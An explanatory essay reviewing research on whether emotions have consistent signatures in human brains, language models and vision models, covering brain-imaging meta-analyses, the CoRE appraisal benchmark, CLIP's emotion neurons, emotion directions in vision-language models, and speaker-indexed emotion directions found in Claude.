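### Do emotions have signatures in the brain?

The main evidence against such signatures comes from *The brain basis of emotion* (Lindquist, Wager and colleagues, 2012), which combined brain-imaging studies of people experiencing or perceiving anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness. Popular theories had assigned most of these emotions to a particular brain region, such as fear to the amygdala and disgust to the insula. If such a theory were right, the region would be active in every instance of its emotion (consistency) and in no other emotion (specificity). The researchers compared how often studies of each emotion reported activity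 near a given point in the brain. They found that every region active for one emotion was also active for at least one other.

Lindquist and colleagues, who include Barrett, see this as evidence that the brain builds emotions from general ingredients, such as core affect, stored concepts, language and attention. They acknowledge that their hypothesis has more flexible requirements than the one they rejected. The failure to find an anger region is therefore stronger evidence against such a region than for their list of ingredients.

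An emotion could also have a signature spread over many brain regions, none of which is specific to it. *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation* argues that earlier researchers may have missed such signatures because their statistical methods weren't suited to finding them. It trains classifiers on activity across many small volumes of the brain at once. *Decoding Spontaneous Emotional States in the Human Brain* also uses pattern recognition and describes earlier studies that matched brain patterns to distinct feelings. *Universal and culture-tuned neural codes for vocal emotion* reports brain patterns in Asian and Western listeners that distinguish five emotions in Japanese and Canadian voices, most strongly in the upper temporal lobes. Those listeners were recognizing emotions in other people, which is closer to what a language model does when it reads a message.

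The two camps overlap somewhat. Barrett is also an author of *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (Wager, Kang and colleagues, 2015), which models brain responses specific to each emotion. *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience*, a review of the dispute, explains that the method produces a summary map for each emotion. Yet *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory* (Gündem, Potočnik and colleagues, 2022), which Barrett also co-wrote, concluded that emotional categories share a common neural basis.

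Both kinds of result can be right, because a classifier can use any reliable difference between fear and anger, even if instances of fear share no single pattern. *More than labels* (Lee and Satpute, 2024) describes earlier work in which most of the brain patterns that predicted fear depended on what people were afraid of. Different regions predicted how afraid people were of heights and of spiders. The paper suggests that fear is a collection of brain states that depend on the person and the situation.

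*More than labels* also found that the brain patterns for emotion words closely resembled those other researchers had found when people felt emotions, even though participants in the word study were not induced to feel anything. Some reported signatures of emotion may therefore be signatures of emotion concepts, which is what Goldenberg and Gross think researchers have found in Claude. If so, a consistent pattern in a person's brain would be no better evidence of an emotion than a consistent pattern in a model.

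An emotion direction in a model is also a spread-out pattern, so it should be compared with the results of brain classifiers, not with the failure to find a single brain region for each emotion.

### What an average hides

The claim that models have consistent patterns is also uncertain, because Sofroniew and colleagues averaged activations across 1,200 stories to get each emotion's direction. If half the fear stories were about heights, with activations near (4, 0), and half were about spiders, with activations near (0, 4), the average would be about (2, 2), which isn't close to any single story. Another 1,200 stories of the same kinds would give almost the same average, so the fear direction would look consistent even though the model represented the two fears very differently.

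A high score on that direction would not reveal the difference either. If we leave out the subtraction of other emotions for simplicity, the height and spider stories both score 2.83 on the direction from (0, 0) to (2, 2). They differ only at right angles to that direction, and the score doesn't measure such differences. A reproducible average therefore can't show that Claude's representation of fear varies too little, though Goldenberg and Gross may be right that it does.

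Other results suggest that instances of an emotion do share something. For example, Reichman and colleagues found that emotion directions from one set of sentences carried over to eight collections of human writing. But the instances could share a component and still differ greatly in everything else. Researchers could test this by measuring how far apart the individual activations are within each emotion and comparing this with the distances between emotions.

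### Comparing people and models on the same situations

That measurement doesn't allow a direct comparison between people and models, because brain scans and model activations have no common units. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025, revised 2026) therefore compares how people and models describe emotional situations. Its benchmark, CoRE (Cognitive Representations of Emotions), has 270 everyday scenarios covering the 15 emotions that Smith and Ellsworth studied. The researchers started from situations Smith and Ellsworth's participants had reported and used GPT-4o to write more. Human annotators and team members then checked and edited the scenarios.

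The researchers asked people and models to imagine having recently been in a situation and felt a named emotion, such as guilt, and then to rate the situation on 17 appraisal scales, including pleasantness, certainty, fairness, effort and responsibility. They recruited 72 people in the United States, each of whom rated 30 scenarios, and kept the data from 41 after removing low-quality responses. On average, 3.7 people rated each scenario. Eight models rated all 270 scenarios, one scale at a time.

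Each scenario's 17 ratings are the coordinates of a point, so the scenarios for one emotion form a cloud of points. To compare two clouds, the researchers used the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other. For two clouds of *n* points each, it is

*W*(*X*, *Y*) = √[ min (1/*n*) Σ |*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|² ]

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing the points. The between-emotion distance is the average over all 105 pairs of emotions. For the within-emotion distance, the researchers split each emotion's scenarios randomly in half, measured the distance between the halves, and averaged over 30 splits. The separation ratio is

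separation ratio = between-emotion distance / within-emotion distance

Suppose there is only one scale, and someone rates two anger scenarios 2 and 4 and two fear scenarios 5 and 7. Each anger rating has to move 3 points to match a fear rating, so the between-emotion distance is 3. The two scenarios for each emotion are 2 points apart, so the ratio is 3/2 = 1.5. If someone else rates the anger scenarios 2.5 and 3.5 and the fear scenarios 5.5 and 6.5, the between-emotion distance is still 3, but the scenarios for each emotion are only 1 point apart, so the ratio is 3. Both raters have the same average idea of each emotion, but the second rater's idea varies less with the situation.

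The ratio was 1.29 for people and 1.90 to 2.53 for the models. For every model, different emotions were further apart, and instances of the same emotion were more alike, than they were for people. These two differences are partly the same finding, because the researchers rescaled the ratings to give each scale the same total spread, so less spread within emotions leaves more between them.

The researchers also trained a classifier to identify the emotion from a scenario's 17 ratings. They scored it by macro-F1. This measure combines the share of each emotion's cases that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that emotion, then averages the results over the 15 emotions. The score was 0.26 with people's ratings and 0.63 to 0.80 with the models', compared with about 0.07 by chance.

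| Rater | Between emotions | Within an emotion | Separation ratio | Ratio with human-sized noise | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 with human-sized noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.65 | 3.60 | 1.29 | – | 0.26 | – |
| QwQ 32B | 5.31 | 2.80 | 1.90 | 1.51 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GPT o4-mini | 5.36 | 2.57 | 2.08 | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Phi-4 | 5.32 | 2.50 | 2.13 | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.39 | 2.45 | 2.20 | 1.72 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
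| DeepSeek R1 | 5.42 | 2.38 | 2.28 | 1.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 5.43 | 2.26 | 2.40 | 1.72 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.38 | 2.22 | 2.43 | 1.66 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.44 | 2.15 | 2.53 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

With people's ratings, the classifier mistook half of the disgust scenarios for contempt and 47 percent of the shame scenarios for guilt. With the models' ratings, it made these mistakes 17 and 23 percent of the time. Yet people's *average* view of each emotion was stable. When the researchers repeatedly divided the participants into two random groups, the groups' average profiles correlated at 0.91. So, as in the example with heights and spiders, the average is reproducible but the individual cases vary widely.

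### What separates one emotion from another

To find out which scales matter, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each pair of emotions. A classifier used the equivalent of 9.1 scales with people's ratings, but only 2.8 to 4.0 with the models'. Of the 840 classifiers for the models, 154 relied on a single scale, while none of those for people did. Pleasantness was usually the most important scale for both. Noise could explain part of the difference, because a classifier has to combine many scales when it can't rely on any one of them.

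People and models separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions about equally well. The largest difference between people and models was in agency, or who is responsible. For people, two emotions that differ in agency were only 1.06 times as far apart as two that share it, which is not a statistically significant difference. For the models, they were 1.11 to 1.19 times as far apart. On agency, the models' ratings are closer than the new participants' ratings to Smith and Ellsworth's account, which uses agency to distinguish guilt, anger and sadness. This may be because the models learned the typical description of each emotion from many writers, including psychologists.

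The models were also better than people at stating what separates two emotions. The researchers asked people and models to score how important each scale was for telling a pair apart, then compared these scores with the scales that actually separated the pair in their ratings. The average rank correlation was 0.24 to 0.55 for the models and 0.06 for people. *Too Categorical to be Human* points out that people may have poor insight into how they make emotional judgments, so the low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that their concepts are less orderly.

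### Could noise explain the difference?

People get tired and misread questions, and these errors would make their emotion concepts look more varied than they are. Each participant had to give 510 ratings, which took a median of one hour in a pilot study, or about seven seconds per rating. Agreement between participants was modest, with a reliability of 0.44 for the averaged ratings, where 1 is perfect.

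The researchers tested whether people disagreed in stable ways, for example whether someone who rated effort unusually high in one half of the scenarios also did so in the other half. Their patterns of disagreement had a correlation of 0.66 between the halves, so the disagreement wasn't just carelessness. This shows that people have consistent personal tendencies, but it doesn't show that their idea of an emotion changes with the situation.

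A more relevant test uses the number of raters. If random errors cause the variation within an emotion, it should shrink as more people rate each scenario. With *k* raters, the researchers expected the squared within-emotion distance to follow

*W*²(*k*) = *A* + *B*/*k*

where *A* is the variation that would remain with unlimited raters and *B* measures the errors. They estimated *A* = 11.17 and *B* = 8.09. The separation ratio rose from 1.09 with one rater per scenario to 1.29 with all of them, and would reach 1.39 with unlimited raters. This is still well below the lowest model's 1.90. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, but it suggests that much of the variation in people's ratings comes from the situations.

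The researchers also added random noise to the models' ratings to match the uncertainty in people's averages. The models' ratios fell to between 1.51 and 1.80, and their macro-F1 scores to between 0.52 and 0.69, all still higher than people's. The evidence was weaker only for QwQ 32B, whose smaller within-emotion distance was statistically significant in just three of five runs.

Without the added noise, the three newest models had the highest ratios, which the researchers take to mean that more capable models are more rigid. The pattern was less clear with the noise: Gemini 3.7 Flash still had the highest ratio, but GPT-5.6 Luna fell below DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI's and Google's newer models were still slightly more rigid than their older ones.

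The paper also claims that different models agree with one another more than different groups of people do. For the same emotion, the average distance was 2.37 between two models and 4.14 between two groups of about five people. This result is less certain than the others. Adding noise to the models' ratings raised the distance between models to 3.76. Giving the models only as many scenarios as each human group had rated raised it by about 0.4. The paper reports these corrections only separately, but if their effects added up, the models would be about as far apart as the groups of people.

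### What the ratings can show

These ratings come from a model's answers rather than its activations, and the model may represent differences between situations that its answers leave out. Zhang and Zhong found that probes could identify emotions from a model's hidden layers better than the model could name them. The findings could also depend on the choice of appraisals, because two kinds of sadness might differ in ways that none of the 17 scales measures.

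The human ratings come from a small group of people in one country. A more diverse group would probably disagree more, and the researchers expect this would widen the gap with the models, but they didn't test it. They also averaged the participants' ratings for each scenario, so the results show how an emotion varies across situations, but not how people differ in their reactions to the same situation. Goldenberg and Gross are concerned with both kinds of variation.

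CoRE supports part of their objection, since the models' ratings do vary less than people's. But it also weakens the contrast they draw between a flexible emotion and a fixed concept. The participants were imagining situations and applying what they know about guilt and fear, much as the models were. They weren't necessarily feeling either emotion, yet their answers still varied more. People's *concepts* of emotions are therefore flexible too, so consistency alone doesn't distinguish a concept from an emotion. The models' concepts seem unusually narrow, which matters if a chatbot's user feels guilt in an atypical way.

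### Labels, personas and training

The models might have given uniform answers because the prompt named the emotion. When the researchers removed the name, the separation ratios fell in all eight models but stayed above people's. Without the name, the models also often described a different emotion from the intended one. Another language model read their descriptions of how they would feel and identified the intended emotion only 53 percent of the time on average, and it never identified contempt in the contempt scenarios. Even when the researchers kept only the scenarios where the description matched the intended emotion, the models' ratios were 1.51 to 1.85, compared with 1.24 to 1.33 for people on the same scenarios.

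Asking the models to play particular people didn't make their answers more human either. Ratings given with personas from the United States, Mexico, Nigeria, Denmark and Japan were statistically indistinguishable from those given without one. Asking about someone else's feelings, instead of the model's own imagined ones, made the separation sharper.

Personality descriptions had a larger effect and lowered the ratio in every model. For example, all eight models judged situations to require more effort when told to be highly neurotic. But in 81 percent of the combinations of model and personality, the ratings moved further from people's. The descriptions that lowered the ratio most tended to make the ratings less like people's. So personas can make a model's answers more varied without making them vary as people's do.

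To see when the uniformity develops, the researchers tested six versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released copies from different stages of training. The within-emotion distance was already lower than people's after the first stage, when the model had learned only to predict text. The between-emotion distance started below people's and grew most during mid-training, which used a lot of reasoning-heavy material. Later training as an assistant made the model more decisive about individual ratings but hardly changed either distance. Assistant training is therefore unlikely to have caused the sharp separation, at least in this small model.

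The researchers suggest that the low variation within emotions may come from learning to predict internet text. The first checkpoint is weak evidence for this, because its ratings also differed little between emotions. A model that gave similar ratings to nearly every scenario could produce the same result. The versions after mid-training are more informative, because their ratings differ clearly between emotions but still vary little within each one.

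## Do vision models represent emotion in the same way?

If language models have narrow concepts of emotion because they learn from text, networks that learn from pictures might have broader ones. But language also influences most vision networks, since some learn from captioned images and others from photographs that people have labeled with emotions. Researchers can find out how much of these networks' concepts of emotion comes from the pictures themselves by comparing them with networks trained without captions or emotion labels.

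### CLIP's emotion neurons

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, combines a vision network with a language network. Training adjusted both so that an image and its caption get a high matching score. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons near the end of the vision network and found dozens that each respond to a particular emotion. One responds to smiles and to pictures of words such as "joy." Another responds to surprised faces, even when most of the face is hidden, and to written slang such as "OMG!" A "creative" neuron responds to art studios. Drawings, animals and body language can also activate these emotion neurons.

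The researchers think these neurons develop because a small change in someone's expression can change the meaning of a picture, and therefore its caption. Similar neurons may develop without training on images and text together. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) found that a transformer trained only on text has neurons that respond to the content of images, although the paper did not study emotion.

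English has many more emotion words than CLIP has emotion neurons. To see how CLIP handles the other words, Goh and colleagues approximated the matching score as

score = *x* · (*W t*) / (|*x*| |*t*|)

Here *x* lists the activations of the visual neurons, *t* is the language network's list of numbers for the caption, and *W* is a fixed matrix. The product *W t* gives each visual neuron a weight, which is positive if the neuron's activity counts in favor of the caption and negative if it counts against it. The researchers computed these weights for captions such as "I am feeling jealous." They then used a regression that keeps only the few neurons that best distinguish one emotion word from the others, and removed some of the remaining neurons by hand. One result was

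intimate = soft smile + heart − sick

Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.5 and −0.4. If a photograph of a smiling couple with a heart-shaped card activates the three neurons at 2, 1 and 0, it scores 1.7 for "intimate" before dividing by the lengths. If one of them is in a hospital bed and the "sick" neuron's activation rises to 2, the score falls to 0.9. When OpenAI announced the research, it called this understanding of intimacy reductive, because people also share intimate moments with loved ones who are ill.

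The sums show that CLIP can match a picture with an emotion word without having a neuron for that word. As a check, the researchers raised the activation of the top neuron in each sum while CLIP processed a blank image, and the score for the emotion word went up.

The researchers also connected the sums to the idea that complex emotions are combinations of basic ones, but the evidence for this is weak. Their regression was designed to keep only a few neurons, so it would produce a short sum for any word. Many of the parts are also not emotions. "Jealous" is success plus grumpiness, "powerful" includes a neuron for lightning, and "embarrassed" includes one for the years 2000 to 2012. "Pressured" includes a neuron for Asian culture, which the researchers suspect is a spurious correlation. CLIP seems to have learned what tends to appear in pictures captioned with these words, including stereotypes.

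The researchers then looked for patterns shared by the weights for all the emotion words, using a method that requires them to choose how many patterns to find. With two, they roughly recovered valence and arousal. With seven, they nearly recovered a familiar list of happy, surprised, sad, bad, disgusted, fearful and angry, but with a group including "loving" and "lonely" in place of disgust. The same weights can therefore resemble the circumplex or a set of basic emotions, depending on how many patterns the researchers choose. The weights also start from captions, so this map of emotions comes partly from the language network.

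### Networks that never learned about emotion

Philip Kragel and colleagues built EmoNet (2019), a network that assigns scenes to emotion categories, from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labeled by the objects in them. They compared EmoNet with activity in people's brains. According to Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks Trained to Recognize Visual Objects*, Kragel's team concluded that representing emotion is an intrinsic property of the visual cortex. EmoNet's success suggests that visual features carry enough information to distinguish the chosen categories, but it can't show that the categories are natural, because people supplied them.

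In *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) tested 180 vision networks that had never received emotion labels. They used 900 photographs that people had rated for arousal, valence and beauty, plus 562 images rated only for beauty. They recorded each network's activations for every image, then predicted the image's average human rating from these activations, using a regression fitted to all the other images.

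Because people's ratings are noisy, the researchers divided the squared correlation between predicted and actual ratings, *r*, by the squared reliability of the ratings:

explainable variance explained = *r*² / *r*²_split

To measure reliability, the researchers split the raters into two halves and correlated the halves' average ratings, then corrected for the smaller group size. For arousal, the networks' average correlation with the ratings was 0.688 and the reliability was 0.963, so the networks explained about 51 percent of the variance that a perfect model could explain (0.688² / 0.963²). The table shows the averages for 72 networks trained on object recognition and tested on the set of 900 photographs.

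| Rating | Network's correlation with the group's ratings | One person's correlation with the rest of the group | Explainable variance explained by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.69 | 0.48 | 51% |
| Valence | 0.66 | 0.64 | 45% |
| Beauty | 0.75 | 0.75 | 57% |

The best purely visual network explained 73 percent, averaged over the ratings and both image sets. The comparison with individual people favors the networks, because the researchers fitted the regressions to group averages while each person reported only their own reaction. Still, the results depend on what the networks learned, since all 72 predicted every rating better after training than with random weights. Object labels weren't essential, because networks that learned from unlabeled images did about as well as those trained to name objects.

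Conwell and colleagues argue that perception may contribute more to people's feelings than many theories suppose. Their results could also have a simpler explanation. The later layers of a vision network can distinguish puppies from open wounds, and a regression fitted to people's ratings can learn which of the two is pleasant. The valence would then come from the ratings rather than the network. The study also can't show whether the circumplex is better than other theories, since nobody rated the photographs for fear, anger or responsibility.

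Liu and colleagues looked for valence in single neurons of VGG-16, another network trained on ImageNet. They showed it pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures from two collections, and called a neuron selective if it responded most to the same category in both. From the fifth layer onward, the trained network had more such neurons than an untrained copy.

They then replaced the network's output layer with one trained to detect, for example, unpleasant pictures. Silencing the neurons that preferred unpleasant pictures reduced its F1 score for such pictures from 0.62 to as low as 0.13 on one collection and from 0.67 to 0.41 on the other. Silencing random neurons had almost no effect. These results show that the new output layer uses the selective neurons, but VGG-16 may not use them as signals of valence when it recognizes objects. Silencing neurons that respond strongly to unpleasant pictures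 could also bias the output layer toward labeling pictures "not unpleasant," which would lower its score even if other neurons still carried the information.

### What a set of face labels assumes

Face datasets can build a theory of emotion into a network more directly. Schuhmann and colleagues compared seven earlier datasets, and six of them, including AffectNet with its 450,000 images, had six to eight emotion categories. A common scheme uses seven labels, Ekman's six emotions plus "neutral." A network trained on these labels learns to group faces by label, so if its activations form seven clusters, the clusters may reflect the labels rather than any natural boundaries between expressions.

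The labels also depend on the assumption that a face shows what the person feels. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Barrett and four colleagues, concluded that facial movements are unreliable signals of emotion. Angry people may not scowl, for example, and people may scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. Suppose 30 of 100 angry people scowl, and so do 45 of 900 people who aren't angry. Scowling is then six times as common among the angry people, but only 40 percent of the people scowling (30 of 75) are angry. So even if anger and scowling were linked everywhere in the world, a scowl could still be a poor basis for judging one person's feelings.

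Researchers who defend partial universality, such as Cowen and Keltner, reply that the debate has focused too much on six emotions and one typical face for each. They argue that people can distinguish dozens of emotions, including embarrassment and triumph, from the face, body and voice, and that six categories miss most of this variation. This is a good objection to seven-label datasets, but it only partly answers Barrett, because observers can agree about what an expression means even if the person making it feels something else.

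*EMONET-FACE* addresses the narrow choice of labels with a finer taxonomy. Schuhmann and colleagues used GPT-4 to extract emotion terms from a 946-page handbook, then worked with psychologists to group 170 terms into 40 categories, including fatigue, pain and intoxication. They drew on Barrett's theory and do not claim the categories are biologically universal. Raters could assign several emotions to one face at different intensities, so a network trained on such ratings doesn't have to treat emotions as mutually exclusive.

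More labels don't make the faces more informative, and the raters still often disagreed about them. For the set of images used to refine their own network, the researchers kept an image as a positive example only if three annotators in turn confirmed the intended emotion. Of the 19,999 starting images, 11,018 passed the first two checks, and the third annotator confirmed about 82 percent of those, leaving fewer than half of the original set. The remaining images probably show the most stereotypical faces. The researchers also gave the network a separate output module for each of the 40 categories, so any separation between the 40 emotions in its outputs is a result of its design.

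### Do images and text share emotion directions?

Newer vision-language models convert pictures into image tokens and process them together with text, so researchers can extract emotion directions from both. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu et al., 2026) does this in Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3, each with about 8 billion parameters. It uses seven sources covering Ekman's six emotions: three sets of stories, two sets of real faces (AffectNet and RAF-DB), generated portraits, and generated scenes. The method follows the one Sofroniew and colleagues used on Claude, except that for pictures it averages over the image tokens.

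The first principal component explained 30 to 46 percent of the variance among the six directions, and the first two together explained 55 to 75 percent. Six directions measured relative to their average span at most five dimensions, so two components would explain 40 percent even if all five were equal. The first component matched human ratings of valence fairly consistently. The second component's match with arousal varied much more and was weak for some sources of both text and images. Van der Ben and colleagues had found a similar dependence on the choice of stories in text models.

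The choice of source affected the relationships among emotions more than the choice of model did. Xing and colleagues used the same kind of rank comparison as Jeong and found a median correlation of 0.95 between two models with the same source, but only 0.66 between two sources in the same model. RAF-DB was the most unusual source. With its faces, disgust was closer to happiness and fear was closer to anger. With most other sources, including AffectNet, which also contains real faces with the same six labels, disgust was usually near anger and fear near surprise. People tend to confuse these same pairs.

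Image and text directions for the same emotion overlapped only a little. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.15 and 0.31. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would usually have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero. Some overlap therefore probably exists, but most of each direction is specific to pictures or to text.

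The relationships among the emotions matched better. The researchers found the rotation that best aligned the image and text directions for five emotions, then applied it to the sixth. For AffectNet and the generated images, the similarity for the sixth emotion was between 0.29 and 0.53. The sixth direction isn't fully independent of the other five, because the researchers measured all six relative to a shared average. Shuffling the emotion labels controls for this. Similarity was clearly higher than in the shuffled versions for all 27 comparisons with AffectNet and the generated images, but for only four of the nine with RAF-DB.

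### Where pictures and words meet

Xing and colleagues looked for where in the network the two kinds of direction become similar by checking which words each direction made more likely. At layer 18, about halfway through, text directions in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 already made emotion words more likely, while image directions also made words for visual content more likely. By about two-thirds of the way through, image directions generally made words for the target emotion more likely too. Visual information about emotion seems to become more like a verbal concept between these layers. Comparing two layers can't locate the change precisely, and a direction could represent emotion earlier without making any emotion word more likely.

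Studies also differ in where they record the activations. *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) subtracts activations for a neutral image from those for an emotional one, pairing both with the same neutral text. It records them at the last input token, just before the model starts its answer, and averages only the cases where the model expressed the target emotion. As in the tests on Claude, the resulting direction may partly reflect the coming answer. Xing and colleagues averaged over the image tokens instead, which gives a direction that reflects the image more closely.

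Despite the low cosine similarity, directions from text could change how a model described a face. Xing and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL faces from AffectNet and asked how the person felt. Adding an emotion direction from images to every image token raised the log-probability of that emotion by 4.96 on average, equivalent to multiplying its probability by about 140. The log-probabilities of the other five emotions fell by 1.43 on average. Text directions had similar effects, and random directions had almost none. In a separate test on RAF-DB, steering changed the predicted emotion for 47 percent of the faces but the predicted gender for only 2 percent.

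This shows that image and text directions have similar effects on the answer, but both may work by promoting the same emotion word. The steered models also described visual cues that fit the new emotion, such as those of an angry face. Steering may have changed how the models interpreted the face, or a model that has already written "angry" may simply continue with details that suit the word. A better test would be to steer the image tokens and ask the model about the position of the eyebrows before asking about the emotion.

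Emotion directions even carried over between models after the researchers aligned the models' activations. Ministral-3's directions did almost nothing when added directly to Qwen3-VL. The researchers then ran 3,000 ImageNet photographs through both models and found the rotation that best matched their activations. After this rotation, adding Ministral-3's image directions to Qwen3-VL raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 3.33. The researchers used no emotion labels to find the rotation, so the result is good evidence that the two models represent these six emotions in similar ways, but it doesn't show why. The models may have learned similar things from similar internet data, and the researchers used the same labeled pictures to extract both sets of directions.

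### When the face and the caption disagree

These experiments don't show how a vision-language model would combine a photograph of a crying woman with the caption "Best day of my life!" The closest evidence from CLIP concerns objects. Goh and colleagues wrote "trash" several times over ordinary photographs, changing less than 8 percent of the pixels, and CLIP classified 95.4 percent of the photographs as waste containers. OpenAI reports that even handwritten text in a photograph can often make the model misclassify it. Because CLIP's happiness neuron responds to both smiles and the written word "joy," a sign reading "joy" might also make CLIP rate an unhappy face as happier, but the researchers did not test this.

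The steering results suggest that emotional information from text can override the emotion shown in a face in newer models, at least if it is strong enough. But Xing and colleagues steered every image token by adding a direction half as long as a typical activation, and a real caption may have a much weaker effect. A direct test would combine faces showing each of the six emotions with captions suggesting each of the six, and compare the models' answers with people's.

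Following the caption would sometimes be right, because the occasion can change what a tearful face means, as with the women crying outside a church. Schuhmann and colleagues treat these effects of context as confounders and avoid them by generating close-ups of faces with controlled backgrounds. On Barrett's account, removing the context removes part of the evidence about what the person feels. The crying woman's caption may be the best evidence that she is happy, though she could mean it sarcastically.

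### Which theories do the pictures support?

| Evidence | Theory it fits | Source of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's weights for emotion words | Circumplex with two patterns; roughly basic emotions with seven | Captions and the number of patterns requested |
| EmoNet and seven-label face classifiers | Separate emotion categories | Mostly the category labels |
| Ratings predicted from purely visual networks | Valence and arousal, but not a ring | Visual features from the network; the two axes from the ratings |
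| *EMONET-FACE* | Many emotions that can overlap | Mostly the taxonomy and rating method |
| Directions in vision-language models | A valence axis; arousal less reliably | Partly the network, but the researchers chose the six emotions |

Valence has the strongest evidence of coming from the networks themselves, because Xing and colleagues found it along the first component without fitting that component to human ratings. But they sorted the pictures by emotion, and four of the six emotions, all except happiness and surprise, are clearly unpleasant. With so few emotions, a component that mainly separated happiness from the rest would also match valence well.

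The differences between sources fit Barrett's prediction that one emotion word will correspond to different patterns in different situations. But AffectNet and RAF-DB may differ in how people labeled the faces as well as in what the faces show. Text and image directions also have similar steering effects, which suggests that the small part they share matters more than their low cosine similarity implies. None of these studies tested appraisal theory by varying who is responsible for an event or how certain its outcome is, and a photograph of a face rarely shows either.

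Networks trained on unlabeled images offer a cleaner test, because neither captions nor labels could have taught them valence. Researchers could show such a network a wide range of emotional pictures, compute the principal components of its activations without sorting the pictures by emotion, and then compare the components with people's ratings. If a leading component matched the valence ratings, valence would be one of the main dimensions along which the activations vary. If valence could be recovered only by fitting a regression to the ratings, the activations would contain information about valence without being organized mainly by it.

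## Whose feelings does a language model represent in a conversation?

A conversation has at least two participants, so it can be unclear whose emotion a language model is representing. Suppose that a user says their boss fired them today without warning after fifteen years and asks for the chatbot's opinion, and that a researcher finds the model's "sad" direction is active. This activity could represent the user's sadness, the sadness of the Assistant (the character the model plays when it answers), or the tone of the reply the model is about to write. These can differ, since the best reply to a furious user is often a calm one.

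### Two readings a few tokens apart

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote this message and seven others in which the user's feeling differs from the tone the researchers expected of the reply. In one, the user calls Claude's last answer useless. In another, the user is sure that weeks of sharp chest pains are nothing to worry about. The researchers scored the emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the period that ends the user's statement and at the colon after "Assistant," the last token before the reply. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.11. The "loving" score rose substantially at the colon in all eight cases, whatever the user felt.

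They then had Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the scores over those tokens. The scores at the colon correlated with the reply's scores at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the scores at the user's period. This means the colon scores share about 76 percent of their variation with the reply's scores, and the period scores about 35 percent. The colon's closeness to the reply can't fully explain this difference, because the period is only a few tokens before the colon and their scores hardly match.

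The three correlations probably don't describe the same set of scores. If they did, the share of the reply's variation that the period and the colon could predict together would be

(0.59² + 0.87² − 2 × 0.11 × 0.59 × 0.87) / (1 − 0.11²) ≈ 1.00

Even allowing for rounding, the two readings would have to predict the reply almost perfectly, which is implausible for eight short samples of text. The 0.11 is also low partly because the researchers chose messages that would make the two readings differ. In a more ordinary transcript, where a user gushes about talking to an AI and the Assistant answers warmly, the "happy" direction was active on both sides of the conversation, while "calm" was active only on the Assistant's.

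The directions therefore mostly follow whoever is speaking or about to speak, and aren't tied to either participant. Sofroniew and colleagues report that if Claude writes a story, the scores track the character's emotions for a while and may return to the Assistant's when the story ends. Even on the user's own words, a score may not match the user's feelings. In the message about an overdose of Tylenol, the "terrified" score rose although the user was cheerful. So a high "sad" score on the message about the lost job could mean that the user is sad, or only that losing a job after fifteen years is sad.

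### Directions for "me" and "you"

The original directions came from stories about a single character. To look for directions that distinguish two speakers, the researchers had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and gave each speaker a randomly chosen emotion, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. They then computed directions for all four combinations of sorting by the human's or the assistant's emotion and taking activations from the human's or the assistant's turns.

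| Activations taken from | Sorted by the human's emotion | Sorted by the Assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| The human's turns | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| The Assistant's turns | Other speaker | Present speaker |

Claude did not have a single direction for "the human is angry", because the direction for the human's anger differed between the human's turns and the Assistant's turns. The directions instead depended on whether the emotion belonged to the present speaker or the other speaker. The human's anger on the human's turns looked much like the Assistant's anger on the Assistant's turns. The two "other speaker" directions, for the Assistant's anger on the human's turns and the human's anger on the Assistant's turns, also resembled each other. Present-speaker and other-speaker directions for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular, so Claude could represent an angry user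 and a calm Assistant at the same token with little interference.

The directions work somewhat like the words "I" and "you," which refer to different people depending on who is talking. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophy paper, calls them "relationally indexed representations." The researchers got very similar directions when they renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2," so the pattern isn't limited to users and assistants. They can't rule out that Claude also has Assistant-specific representations that their method missed.

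Both sets of directions arrange the emotions in much the same way, with similar emotions close together. The directions from the stories resemble the present-speaker set. On the 12 test messages that each suggest one emotion, scores from the story directions and the present-speaker directions shared about 66 percent of their variation on average. The scores for "calm" and "loving" agreed much less, so the rise in "loving" before Claude's replies might look different if researchers measured it with the present-speaker directions.

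### Recognizing a feeling or reacting to it?

An other-speaker direction could represent the user's emotion, the Assistant's reaction to it, or both. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this by steering Claude's reply to "Hi, Claude." Adding the present-speaker direction for fear produced a frightened reply that asked for help. Adding the other-speaker direction for fear produced reassurance, including the words "You're safe," and adding the one for anger produced an apology.

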